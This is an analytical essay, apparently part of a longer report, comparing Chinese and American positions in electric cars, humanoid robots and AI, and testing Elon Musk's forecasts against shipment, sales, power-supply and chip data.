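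The United States has a second barrier that may matter more, a rule on connected vehicles that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. Connected vehicles are cars that communicate with outside networks, as practically all new ones do. The rule bans Chinese-linked software in these cars starting with the 2027 model year and Chinese-linked communications hardware starting with the 2030 model year. Companies under Chinese control may not sell connected cars even if they build them in America, so opening a factory in Ohio could help BYD avoid a tariff but not this rule.

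A country can lead the world in electric cars even if it is shut out of the American market, because Americans buy few of them. They bought 262,500 in the third quarter of 2026 (Victor, 2026, *BYD vende mais elétricos em um mês que os EUA*), about 6% of the world's battery-electric sales. BYD alone sold 305,743 in October. American trade barriers protect factories in America, as well as those in Mexico, Europe, Japan and South Korea that supplied nearly 40% of American electric-car sales in 2025, but they don't help American companies sell cars in countries like Brazil or Thailand.

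The EU imposed duties on Chinese electric cars in 2024, and imports from China held a little under 20% of its electric-car market in 2025, about the same as the year before. The duties did not apply to plug-in hybrids, so Chinese companies shipped more of those, and the EU has now begun a temporary procedure to limit hybrids with quotas, according to 中财网's *比亚迪11月销量破50万 海外本地化提速对冲贸易壁垒* (2026). Canada had matched the American 100% tariff, but in early 2026 it agreed to cut the rate for around 50,000 Chinese cars in return for lower Chinese tariffs on Canadian farm products.

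Chinese carmakers are responding by building abroad. BYD already makes cars in Brazil, plans to open a factory in Hungary by the end of 2026, and wants to buy a plant in Hambach, France, from the British company Ineos, according to 凤凰网's *比亚迪11月全球销量500170辆 海外大涨31%连涨7个月* (2026). Chinese companies' capacity abroad is still small, at about 1.7 million cars a year in 2025 compared with 29 million in China, and their battery-electric lines in Thailand ran at around 20% of capacity. Many foreign plants only assemble kits shipped from China, which is why Brazil has raised its tariffs on kits.

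### Tesla's Shanghai factory

The size of China's lead in electric cars depends on whether cars are counted by where they are made or by who owns the factory. Tesla's largest factory, in Shanghai, delivered about 850,000 cars in 2025, roughly half of the company's total. Those cars made up about 5% of China's electric-car output and more than a quarter of all the electric cars that North American companies sold that year. China's lead in output is therefore not simply an American failure, since it includes Tesla's production.

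The other senses of "dominate" also lead to conflicting conclusions about Tesla's Shanghai factory. Tesla's shareholders receive the profits and its engineers designed the cars, but Chinese workers build them, largely from Chinese parts. The Chinese government could stop production, and in a serious dispute between the United States and China it would control the factory, even though Tesla owns it.

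Tesla's importance among China's electric car exporters is shrinking. It ranked fourth in November 2026, exporting 31,138 cars to BYD's 168,429. Its share of the Chinese-made electric cars imported by the EU fell from 30% in 2023 to 10% in 2025. China's exports used to consist largely of foreign brands made in Chinese factories, but four in five of the cars now come from Chinese companies. Musk's forecast about finished products has held up well on this point.

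### Tesla's turn to robots and American policy

In an interview with Axios in March 2026, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called Musk "one of the great disappointments" of the age and accused him of surrendering the electric-car market to China by turning Tesla towards robots. Newsom also blamed the Trump administration for removing federal incentives and rules that favoured electric cars, saying "I think this is Trump, not just Elon Musk." Musk and Tesla do not appear to have replied.

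The sales figures fit the charge against Trump better than the one against Musk. A federal tax credit of $7,500 expired on 30 September 2025. American electric-car sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about 40% lower than a year earlier, when buyers were rushing to claim the credit, and about 24% lower than in the same quarter of 2024, before the rush. Tesla's worldwide deliveries rose 8.8% in the first nine months of 2026. Reuters' *Tesla quarterly deliveries beat as Europe demand recovers* (2026) says that European demand made up for the lost American incentives and tougher competition in China. Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X and plans to use the space for Optimus, but deliveries outside its two main models fell by only about 7,600 in the third quarter, less than 2% of its total deliveries.

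Newsom has a stronger case on small, cheap cars. Very small and subcompact models made up 59% of the battery-electric cars that China exported in November, and Tesla sells nothing in those classes. In October 2024 Musk said that an ordinary $25,000 Tesla would be "pointless", because he expected cars to drive themselves. He was betting on robotaxis more than on humanoids, but that decision left the cheap end of the market to BYD. Musk also shares some responsibility for the subsidy policy. In July 2024 he wrote, "Take away the subsidies. It will only help Tesla."

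Neither man explains most of China's lead, because Chinese companies were already selling more than half of the world's electric cars before Trump returned to office. Chinese cars can't enter the United States, so the electric car sales that America lost in 2026 went mostly to petrol cars, not to BYD. But American factories that build fewer electric cars gain less of the scale that makes Chinese electric cars cheap, and that damage is slower and harder to measure.

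### Musk's earlier forecasts about Chinese cars

In a 2011 television interview with Bloomberg, Musk laughed when asked about the Chinese carmaker BYD as a competitor. By May 2023 he was calling its cars "highly competitive".

In November 2023 Musk forecast that the ten leading carmakers would be Tesla and nine Chinese companies. That is far from true. Toyota and Volkswagen still sell the most cars, and Tesla is outside the top ten by volume. But Musk gave no date, so the forecast could yet come true, and BYD's rise to fourth place is the best evidence for it so far.

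His January 2024 forecast that Chinese companies would demolish most rivals if there were no trade barriers has held up better, and we can check it by comparing markets. Chinese imports make up more than half of electric-car sales where barriers are mostly low, under a fifth in the EU, where barriers are moderate, and almost none in the United States. But barriers are not the only difference, since Europe and America also have large carmakers of their own and buyers who are used to them. Chinese companies have also not demolished any rivals yet. Toyota and Hyundai can build 1.2 million cars a year in Southeast Asia, where Chinese electric cars are spreading fastest, but they built fewer than 2,500 electric cars there in 2025.

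## Humanoid robots: who builds them and what they can do

Chinese companies lead in humanoid robots by a wider margin than in electric cars. They made between 83% and 97% of the humanoids shipped in 2025 and the first half of 2026, depending on the count. But most of those robots went to stages, shops, classrooms and laboratories. Few do the factory work that Musk wants from Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, which the company has not yet sold.

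### Musk's three hard problems

In the February interview, Musk said that humanoid robots pose only three hard problems: real-world intelligence, the hand and manufacturing at scale.

The rest of the body is also difficult to build. An actuator moves each joint using an electric motor, gears, sensors that measure position and force, and electronics that control the current. Small motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force, so the gears trade speed for torque. To hold a 10 kg box 60 cm in front of its shoulders, a robot needs about 59 newton-metres of torque, not counting the weight of its arms. A motor that fits inside a shoulder may supply one or two newton-metres before gearing. Holding a box still does no mechanical work, so all the electricity the motors draw turns into heat. Musk stressed that Optimus must carry heavy objects for long periods without overheating.

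A machine's degrees of freedom are the separate ways in which it can move. An elbow has one and a shoulder three. A human hand has more than twenty, and Musk said the hand is harder to engineer than the rest of the robot combined. The hand Tesla showed in late 2024 has 22, twice as many as its predecessor. That many motors don't fit in a palm, so Tesla put them in the forearm, where they pull the fingers by cables, much as muscles pull tendons. Thin cables and tiny gears wear out. According to a Chinese account of Tesla's shareholder meeting in December 2026, Musk pointed out that human hands repair themselves, while a robot's hand has to be both dexterous and durable.

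Musk expects to adapt the software from Tesla's cars to give the robots intelligence. A Tesla takes in about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, mostly video, and puts out two kilobytes of control commands, 750,000 times less. The software has to pick out details that matter, such as a traffic light, and ignore others, such as the leaves on a tree. A robot's software has to do the same with many more outputs.

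Patel saw two difficulties with this. A car has little to control besides steering and speed, whereas a humanoid has dozens of joints. And Tesla's software can learn from millions of hours of driving recorded by customers, but nobody will buy a robot that doesn't yet work just to provide training data. Musk agreed that this was "an important limitation".

### The Optimus Academy

Musk proposed an "Optimus Academy", in which at least 10,000 robots, and perhaps 20,000 to 30,000, would practise tasks by trial and error while millions of simulated robots did the same in software. Simulated practice is cheap, but simulators never model friction, soft materials or finger grip exactly, so a skill learned there can fail on a real machine. Engineers call this the sim-to-real gap. Tesla would use the real robots to find errors in its simulation.

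Even at full size, the academy would produce much less data than the cars do. If 10,000 to 30,000 robots each practised for 8,000 hours a year, they would record 80 to 240 million hours. Musk said Tesla would soon have 10 million cars on the road. If people drive each of them for an hour a day, that is about 3.65 billion hours a year. Driving data also shows people doing the task properly, while a robot learning by trial and error mostly records failures at first. The academy does have the advantage that Tesla can choose what its robots practise, whereas most driving is uneventful. 凤凰网科技 reported that in December Tesla was still building the academy and planned to start with data from humans before letting the robots practise.

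Under this plan, solving the first of Musk's problems depends on solving the third. An academy of 10,000 robots would need at least twenty times as many as Tesla seems to have made in 2025. China's largest maker, AgiBot, shipped nearly 10,000 in the first half of 2026, and Chinese data centres and research institutes already buy humanoids to collect training data. Their data sets are still small, at tens of thousands of hours in total, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), but China has enough robots to enlarge them.

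### Counting the robots

Market-research firms, the usual source of shipment figures, disagree on the totals. Omdia put world shipments in 2025 at about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026), while IDC put them above 18,000. For the first half of 2026, the Californian firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to GDN Online. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC nearly 25,000, as Koetsier reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

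The two largest makers are AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, and Unitree, from Hangzhou.

| Estimator and period | World total | AgiBot | Unitree | Share of Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, 2025 | about 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 | 83% to 91% (calculated below) |
| IDC, 2025 | over 18,000 | – | – | 95% |
| Smart Analytics Global, January–June 2026 | about 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | over 97% |
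| Counterpoint, January–June 2026 | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | at least 86% |
| IDC, January–June 2026 | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 | 95% |

Counterpoint's 86% is the combined share of only the five largest makers, all of them Chinese. The firm counted another 16,000 robots in the third quarter, bringing its total for the year to more than 38,000, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

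Some of the disagreement is probably over what counts as a humanoid. AgiBot's G2, which works in factories, has arms like a person's but rolls on wheels, and IDC has a category for wheeled humanoids. A child-sized robot that dances and a full-size robot that lifts crates each count as one unit. Companies' own figures can also be higher than the estimates. China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026) gives Unitree's 2025 shipments as 5,500, almost a third more than Omdia's January estimate.

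In July 2026 Musk answered "For now" to a claim that China ships about 90% of the world's humanoids. Omdia's figures for 2025 are close to that. AgiBot, Unitree and UBTECH, a Shenzhen company that shipped 1,000, together made 80% of the total. Three smaller Chinese makers shipped between 150 and 500 each, according to Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*. Including them brings the Chinese share to between 83% and 91%. Barclays estimated 85% for the same year, Fortune (2026) reported.

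"For now" is a prediction that Chinese makers' share will fall, but there was no sign of that by the middle of 2026. IDC put the share at 95% in both periods. Makers outside China together accounted for the other 5%, or about 1,250 robots in six months.

### Prices and sizes

Musk was right to tell Patel that Optimus is a different kind of machine from Unitree's $6,000 to $13,000 humanoids. Unitree's R1, launched in 2025 at about $5,900, is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs about 25 kg. Its G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kg, and the basic version has no working fingers. Optimus is 1.8 metres tall.

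For humanoid robots of the same proportions, weight grows with the cube of height, and the torque needed at each joint grows with the fourth power. A 1.8-metre robot therefore needs nearly four times the torque of a 1.3-metre one, which requires bigger motors, stronger gears and better cooling.

Musk said that Optimus would cost more than a small robot without much intelligence, "but not a lot more". 凤凰网科技 reported that by December its manufacturing cost was approaching the expected cost of the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, which Tesla sells for $29,990, according to Modern Robotics. If Optimus costs about that much to build, it will cost two to five times as much as the Unitree robots that Patel mentioned, contrary to Musk's claim. A fairer comparison is with the average humanoid, which sold for just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier,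 according to IDC figures cited by Koetsier.

### Who buys them, and for what

Chinese customers bought about 78% of the humanoids in IDC's count. Since Chinese companies made 95% of them, they must have sold at least 4,000 robots abroad in six months.

About 69% of the robots went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from nearly 84% a year earlier. Counterpoint groups the uses differently but found a similar pattern. Entertainment, research and collecting training data accounted for more than 60%, and guiding and serving the public for about 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses for 5%, together about 4,000 robots.

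TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it reports that more than 70% of shipments went to industrial and commercial uses. The difference is probably that "commercial" includes robots rented out to dance at shows. AgiBot's small X2 is popular with Chinese companies in this business.

Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) describes some of AgiBot's installations. More than 300 of the company's robots perform and lead educational tours at a theme park in Hengqin, in southern China. Another 100 work as shopping guides in ASDA supermarkets for more than ten hours a day. At a tablet computer factory in Nanchang, G2 robots check the quality of sound and connections at the speed of the production line. Only the factory work resembles what Musk describes, but theme parks and shops accounted for most of the growth in the third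 quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

The humanoid robot business is still tiny. IDC puts its worldwide revenue in the first half of 2026 at a little over $740 million, less than 2% of BYD's revenue over six months.

Chinese officials have publicly worried about a bubble. In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country had more than 150 humanoid companies, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li warned that a flood of very similar products could leave less room for research. Shipment figures support this concern. China has more than 400 humanoid models, according to China Money Network, but AgiBot and Unitree make about three quarters of the robots. Other companies' models average perhaps a dozen robots each in six months.

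Some of these companies will surely fail, but this would not necessarily help American ones. The number of registered electric-car makers in China fell from around 500 in 2019 to about 100 in 2023, and BYD grew throughout. Unitree is already profitable and has listed in Shanghai, in an offering that was due to raise 6.1 billion yuan (roughly $900 million). Tesla reports no revenue from Optimus, so Chinese companies probably earn most of whatever profit there is in humanoids today. China can therefore claim to dominate humanoids by profit, which it cannot do in cars, though the humanoid market is very small.

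### What robots share with electric cars

Electric cars and humanoid robots use many of the same kinds of parts. Both have compact motors with rare-earth magnets, and power electronics that convert a battery's steady current into the rapidly changing currents that drive the motors. Both also use cameras, position sensors and a computer that can run AI models without a connection to a data centre. A company that buys these parts for a million cars a year knows the suppliers and has engineers who can test the parts.

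Humanoid robots use small batteries, which limits the advantage China gets from its lead in making them. The Optimus prototype that Tesla showed in 2022 carried 2.3 kilowatt-hours, compared with about 60 in a typical electric car. A million such robots would need as many cells as about 38,000 cars, the number BYD sells in four days. Magnets are a bigger problem for Tesla. In April 2025, Chinese export licences for magnets held up Optimus.

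Several carmakers are developing humanoid robots. Xpeng, a Chinese electric-car maker, showed one called Iron in November 2025 and planned to mass-produce it by the end of 2026. Xiaomi, GAC and Chery also have humanoids. BYD intends to sell them through its dealers worldwide but has given no date for mass production, as Ren reported in *China’s EV giants challenge Tesla in race to commercialise humanoid robots* (2026). Carmakers also buy humanoids. UBTECH sells many of its robots to car factories, and in 2026 it raised the shipment target for its industrial model from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000.

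In April 2026 Tesla's China president said that the company's Shanghai factory could eventually make humanoid robots, Ren reported. Any Optimus robots built there would add to China's share of output, as the Tesla cars built there do now.

### Is there really no supply chain?

China already has a supply chain for humanoid robots, so Musk's claim that Optimus has no existing supply chain is only partly right. Chinese companies have shipped tens of thousands of humanoids, and they buy more than 90% of the key parts in China, according to China Money Network.

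The existing supply of parts may still not suit Optimus. Unitree develops all its core components itself, which suggests that even the companies with the best access to suppliers can't buy everything they want. Quantity is another problem. The 2022 prototype had 28 actuators in its body, about half of them rotary and half linear (pushing and pulling like a piston). A million such robots would need about 14 million precision gearboxes for the rotary actuators and as many precision screws for the linear ones, not counting the hands. The roughly 600,000 industrial robots that factories worldwide installed in 2025 needed 3.6 million gearboxes, at six joints each.

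When a shareholder asked in December where the gears for a million robots would come from, Musk said that Tesla was inventing new ways to make gears but named no suppliers, according to Modern Robotics. He said that some of these methods are more than ten times as productive as existing ones, and that Tesla's German automation engineers have an important part in the work. Tesla will either make other components itself or help suppliers build the capacity to make them.

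Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for the second version of Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Musk is right that nobody sells Optimus's exact parts, but most of the companies best placed to learn to make them are in China, where his competitors can hire them too.

### Optimus's targets and results

In January 2025 Musk told investors that 2026 would be the year things went "ballistic", as Steiner reported in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (2025). The table compares his main targets for Optimus with what followed. The 2025 production figure is Omdia's estimate of shipments, so it may not count robots that Tesla built and kept.

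| When Musk spoke | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Customers could receive one within three to five years | Orders had not opened by December 2026 |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own use in 2025, high production for other companies in 2026 | A few hundred at most in 2025, no outside sales in 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 in 2025, or at least several thousand | 150 to 500 |
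| March 2025 | About 5,000 in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | 150 to 500 in 2025, and nowhere near 50,000 in 2026 |
| April 2025 | Thousands at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025, a million a year by 2030 | In January 2026 Musk said that Optimus was not yet doing material work in the factories; the second target is open |
| December 2026 | Useful robots in volume around the fourth quarter of 2027, deliveries to other companies around the end of that year | Open |

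Musk has been much less accurate about production numbers than about dates. He missed his 2025 production targets by a factor of at least ten. Over 29 months, his date for selling robots to other companies moved from 2026 to the end of 2027. That delay is shorter than the time that passed, which is at least consistent with Tesla eventually selling them.

Musk now describes the task more cautiously. He told shareholders in December that producing Optimus at scale is at least ten times as hard as designing a prototype, and up to a hundred times as hard for some parts, according to 凤凰网科技. A commercial robot has to run for months without the engineers who stand next to it during a demonstration.

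Tesla has begun production on a line in Fremont, California, with a long-term target of a million robots a year, and has started building a second, larger plant in Austin. IDC expects about 750,000 humanoids to ship worldwide in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global expects half a million. Musk told Patel and Collison that output follows an S-curve, which starts "agonizingly slow", then accelerates and finally levels off. The world market roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, according to Counterpoint. If Tesla makes 5,000 robots in 2028 and then quadruples its output every year, it would reach a million a year around the beginning of 2032, about two years later than Musk predicted in April 2025.

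### Musk on his rivals

In April 2025, Musk ranked Tesla first in humanoid robots, with Chinese companies below it, and said that no company in any country could match Tesla. He did not explain the ranking, as Lim noted in *Elon Musk worries Chinese companies will fill out the world's top 10* (2025). The ranking was wrong by shipments within the year, since AgiBot alone shipped at least ten times as many robots as Tesla in 2025. He may have been right if he meant the quality of the technology, but nobody outside Tesla can compare Optimus properly because the company has not put it on sale.

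In December 2026, Musk made the narrower claim that all his rivals in mass production were Chinese. He was answering a shareholder's question about other American companies, and he did not rule out later rivals from outside China. He added that American society had valued manufacturing too little. He no longer appeared to take Tesla's first place for granted.

The answer was a little unfair to Hyundai. The South Korean carmaker controls Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the Atlas humanoid, and in January 2026 it announced plans for an American factory that could build 30,000 robots a year by 2028. The factory's output is still only planned, as is most of Optimus's production. Hyundai also has experience building millions of cars, which Musk regards as the scarce ability.

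### How capable are the robots?

Walking and running are largely solved. In April 2026 more than 100 teams entered a half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing, and IDC reports that some of the robots ran faster than people. But only 38% of the teams let their robots navigate entirely by themselves. Engineers train running largely in simulation, which works well because a foot landing on hard ground is fairly simple to model. Fingers closing around a loose cable are much harder to model, and most useful work requires that kind of handling.

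For such work, developers increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Some now add a world model, which predicts what the robot will see after it moves, so the robot can plan several steps ahead. Counterpoint expects this combination to cope better with changing surroundings and to learn new tasks from few examples. AgiBot is developing its own models as well as its robots.

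The best recent factory result comes from an American company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That is impressive for a machine that works from camera images in a real factory, but not enough for unsupervised work. A robot handling 120 parts an hour would fail about five times an hour, and someone would have to stay nearby unless it could correct its own mistakes.

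General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. That is a good score for a general-purpose model, and it suggests that general progress in AI will carry over to robots. But the test was simulated, so it is little guide to problems of grip, wear or heat in physical robots. Musk's design for Optimus would use a language model, Grok, mainly to plan and assign the robots' tasks, while a separate, faster system would move the joints.

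American companies therefore have an advantage in the first of Musk's three problems, and Chinese companies have a large one in the third. Neither side leads on the hand, since neither has shown one that lasts for years in a factory. Whether the American advantage offsets the Chinese one depends partly on how easily each side can obtain what it lacks. An American company can buy a Unitree robot today and run its own software on it, as many laboratories do. A Chinese maker can use any published model and may be able to license others. Software is easier to move between countries than a network of gear and motor suppliers, which favours China in the long run.

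America has a better chance of winning the profits. If robot bodies become cheap and similar while good models remain scarce, the owners of the models could earn most of the money even though Chinese factories build most of the robots. Apple has done this for years with phones that Chinese workers assemble. But American models would have to stay clearly better at physical work, and Chinese companies have many more robots to collect the data they need to catch up.

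## Artificial intelligence: electricity, chips and models

Of the three industries, AI is the one China is furthest from dominating, because it is short of chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, will supply roughly 200 times as much computing power this year as Huawei, its main Chinese rival. But China has far more spare electricity than the United States. Musk thinks this will soon matter more, because American companies will own chips they can't power while China learns to make its own.

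### Why Musk expects power to run short

Musk told Patel and Collison that chip output is growing exponentially, while electricity output outside China is hardly growing at all. He argues that chips will eventually need more power than their owners can find. After that, a new chip will be useless until somebody builds a power plant for it, and the country that builds power plants fastest will be able to run the most AI. China will add more than 3,400 GW of generating capacity over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*.

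Musk told a meeting of G20 ministers on 1 September 2026 that AI chip production was rising by 40% to 50% a year and available power outside China by 10% to 20% (IANS, 2026). At the midpoints of those ranges, chip production grows about 26% a year relative to power, so a country with 50% more power than its chips need would run short in less than two years. In February he had described power outside China as "more or less flat", though in September he may have meant only the power that data centres can get.

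Musk also said that newcomers underestimate how much power a data centre needs. His rule is that 330,000 Nvidia GB300 chips need about 1 gigawatt of generating capacity, or 3 kilowatts each. The chip itself draws at most about 1.4 kilowatts. The table below works backwards from his total, using the allowances he gave for cooling and maintenance.

| What the power plant has to cover | Kilowatts per chip | For 330,000 chips |
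|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 1.4 | about 460 MW |
| Plus networking, storage and ordinary processors | about 1.8 | about 590 MW |
| Plus 40% for cooling on the hottest day | about 2.5 | about 830 MW |
| Plus 20% to 25% so that generators can stop for servicing | 3.0 to 3.2 | about 1 GW |

Multiplying the chip's rating by the number of chips gives less than half the power plant capacity required. The rule sizes the plant for the hottest hour. Most hours are cooler, so average electricity use over a year is lower.

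### Turbines, grid connections and neighbours

Collison asked why companies don't just build power plants beside their data centres. Musk answered that the makers of gas turbines are sold out through 2030. The scarce parts are the spinning blades and the fixed vanes that direct hot gas onto them. The gas is hotter than the metal's melting point, so manufacturers cast the parts with tiny cooling channels inside. They also grow many of the blades as single crystals to keep the metal from slowly stretching. According to Musk, only three companies in the world do this casting, and buyers can get every other turbine part 12 to 18 months sooner. He expects SpaceX and Tesla to have to cast their own blades and vanes.

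Connecting to the grid is slow too. High-voltage lines run past Colossus 2, the data centre xAI built in Memphis, but connecting to them takes a year, Musk said on the Moonshots podcast in January, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. So xAI assembled a gigawatt of gas turbines of 10 to 50 MW each, which means between 20 and 100 machines. During training, thousands of chips compute at once, then pause together to exchange results, so demand can collapse for a tenth of a second, faster than a generator can respond. Tesla's large batteries absorb these swings to protect the turbines.

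Data centres in America also face local opposition, and a company can use money to overcome a wait for turbines more easily than a hostile county council. Most Americans now oppose the building of data centres, according to polls cited by TechCentral.ie, and complain of noise and higher electricity bills.

Musk's own figures suggest one way round the shortage. American power plants can produce more than 1,000 GW, he said, but average use is only about 500 GW, because the system has to meet peak demand. He concluded that cars and robots can charge at night. Data centres could also use the spare capacity if they can cut their use for a few hours when demand peaks. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that the American grid could take 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly consumption. That is five times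 the shortage Musk forecasts for 2027. Data centres would still have to wait for a connection, and utilities would have to agree to the arrangement.

### What dear electricity does to costs

Patel opened the interview by pointing out that energy is only 10% to 15% of the cost of owning and running a data centre. Chips make up most of the rest. Doubling the price of electricity therefore adds 10% to 15% to the total cost, and tripling it adds 20% to 30%. Even if Chinese data centres paid half the American price for power, they would not gain much of an advantage.

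Musk did not dispute the figure but said the power isn't there to buy. Suppose a company expects its chips to earn money for five years, but they sit in a warehouse for the first year for lack of power. The company must then recover the 85% to 90% of its costs that aren't energy over four years, which raises its cost per year of useful work by more than 20%, a bigger increase than if it had paid double for electricity. Owners of idle chips should therefore be willing to pay very high prices for small turbines, diesel engines, fuel cells or batteries, which is roughly what xAI did.

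Musk and Patel disagree about how quickly supply responds to a high price. In January, Dave Blundin, a host of Moonshots, argued that an AI chip's output is so valuable that its owner would find somewhere to run it, if necessary by scattering chips around the world to answer users' questions and gathering them again later for training. Musk conceded that the chips would be turned on eventually but said he was talking about how quickly that would happen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, argued similarly in *Is Almost Everyone Wrong About America's AI Power Problem?* (2025) that developers could afford enough gas, solar and flexible grid power to keep growing.

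Blundin and Epoch AI have the stronger argument for the next few years, because higher prices can bring in every other kind of generator but can't speed up a foundry expansion that takes years.

### Did unpowered chips pile up in 2026?

Musk has made versions of this forecast since May 2025, when he told CNBC that companies would start having trouble with power generation by the middle or end of 2026, according to Newsio (2025). On Moonshots he said that power would be the limit in nine to twelve months. In February he told Patel that chips would be "piling up" towards the end of the year. By September he was forecasting a shortfall of at least 15 GW in 2027. The date has slipped by about a year, less than is usual for his forecasts.

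Musk had some evidence from the start. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that two data centres in Santa Clara, California, might stand empty until they could get electricity.

But American companies kept switching on larger sites. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, with record-holders including sites used by Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Musk also got the power he expected for his own site, Colossus 2, though perhaps a few months late. In January he expected it to have a gigawatt that month and 1.5 GW around April. In September, Epoch AI put its IT power, the part that reaches the computing equipment, at 946 MW, which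 takes about 1.6 GW of generation by Musk's allowances for cooling and servicing.

Companies rarely disclose how many of their chips are idle, so a modest pile-up could go unnoticed. A large one would probably have caused a visible fall in chip orders. The forecast for 2027 cannot be tested yet. Fifteen gigawatts running all year would use about 131 TWh, or 3% of American generation. The EIA expects American output to grow by less than that in 2026, by 114 TWh, so a shortage of that size is plausible. Musk suggested at the G20 that other countries could build power plants and offer the electricity to AI companies. If they do, an American shortage would send some data centres abroad without benefiting China.

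### Why China is short of chips

Musk blamed China's shortage of advanced chips on its lack of ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon. The finest detail a machine can print is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is about 0.3 in good factory conditions. ASML's most common extreme-ultraviolet machine uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and has an aperture of 0.33, so it can print details of about 12 nanometres. The best machines China has been able to buy use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 43.

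Chinese factories get below that limit by printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Each pass adds cost and has to line up almost perfectly with the others, so more chips come out faulty. Huawei's suppliers have used this method to reach the so-called 5 to 7 nanometre range, and Epoch AI describes the company as stuck there. These names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip, and Musk called 2 nanometres "just a marketing number" on Moonshots. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, is several steps ahead and already sells a 2-nanometre process.

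Memory is at least as big a problem. An AI chip needs data to reach it quickly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. South Korean and American companies make nearly all of this memory, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it to use in 2026 as Huawei does and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives Nvidia about 200 times as much computing power in total. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times as Chinese memory factories expand, but its advantage per gigabyte to grow to nine times, which would leave it with about 100 times Huawei's computing power. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

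These estimates cover only one of several Chinese companies that design AI chips. They also exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so including every company on both sides would probably not improve China's relative position much.

Musk argued in January that China would catch up anyway, because improvements at the cutting edge bring diminishing returns and being a step behind matters less and less. He said China "probably will have more chips" than anyone, as quoted by climateerinvest. Older data gives his argument a little support. The speed at which Chinese chips move data to and from memory improved by about 24% a year from 2017 to 2025, and Epoch AI found that they were closing the gap with Western chips on that measure. However, Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei up to 2028 counts against his argument. Huawei plans to stack circuits vertically, which packs in more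 transistors without finer printing, but its first AI chip to use the method is not due until 2030.

That fits Musk's February forecast of "pretty compelling" Chinese chips in three or four years reasonably well, since a chip can be compelling without being the best. In September he went further, telling Chinese state television that China would close its computing gap through lithography and chipmaking in two to three years, 刘 reported. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine that produced the right light but no working chips. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took almost twenty years to get from its first prototype to chips on the market. China should be quicker, because it can learn from ASML's example and has hired some of its former engineers.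 But it would be astonishing if China built the machines and factories and matched America's output in two to three years.

### Export controls and the H200

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, largely because of American pressure. Musk told Collison that without the ban, China "would be outputting vast numbers of chips". That is hard to reconcile with his doubt that government can do much, because if he is right, a government decision has done more to hold back Chinese AI than any American invention.

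Governments can also undo such decisions. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such sales case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, and capped the sales at half the number of chips sold to American customers. The H200 is an older chip, but Huawei has trouble matching it in quantity.

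Buying three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research group that wants to keep the controls. China could easily power them, because even with cooling and other equipment they would draw about 4 GW, or a third of one percent of its electricity. The possibility that China could run surplus American chips on its own surplus power is the strongest reason to take premise 1 seriously for AI.

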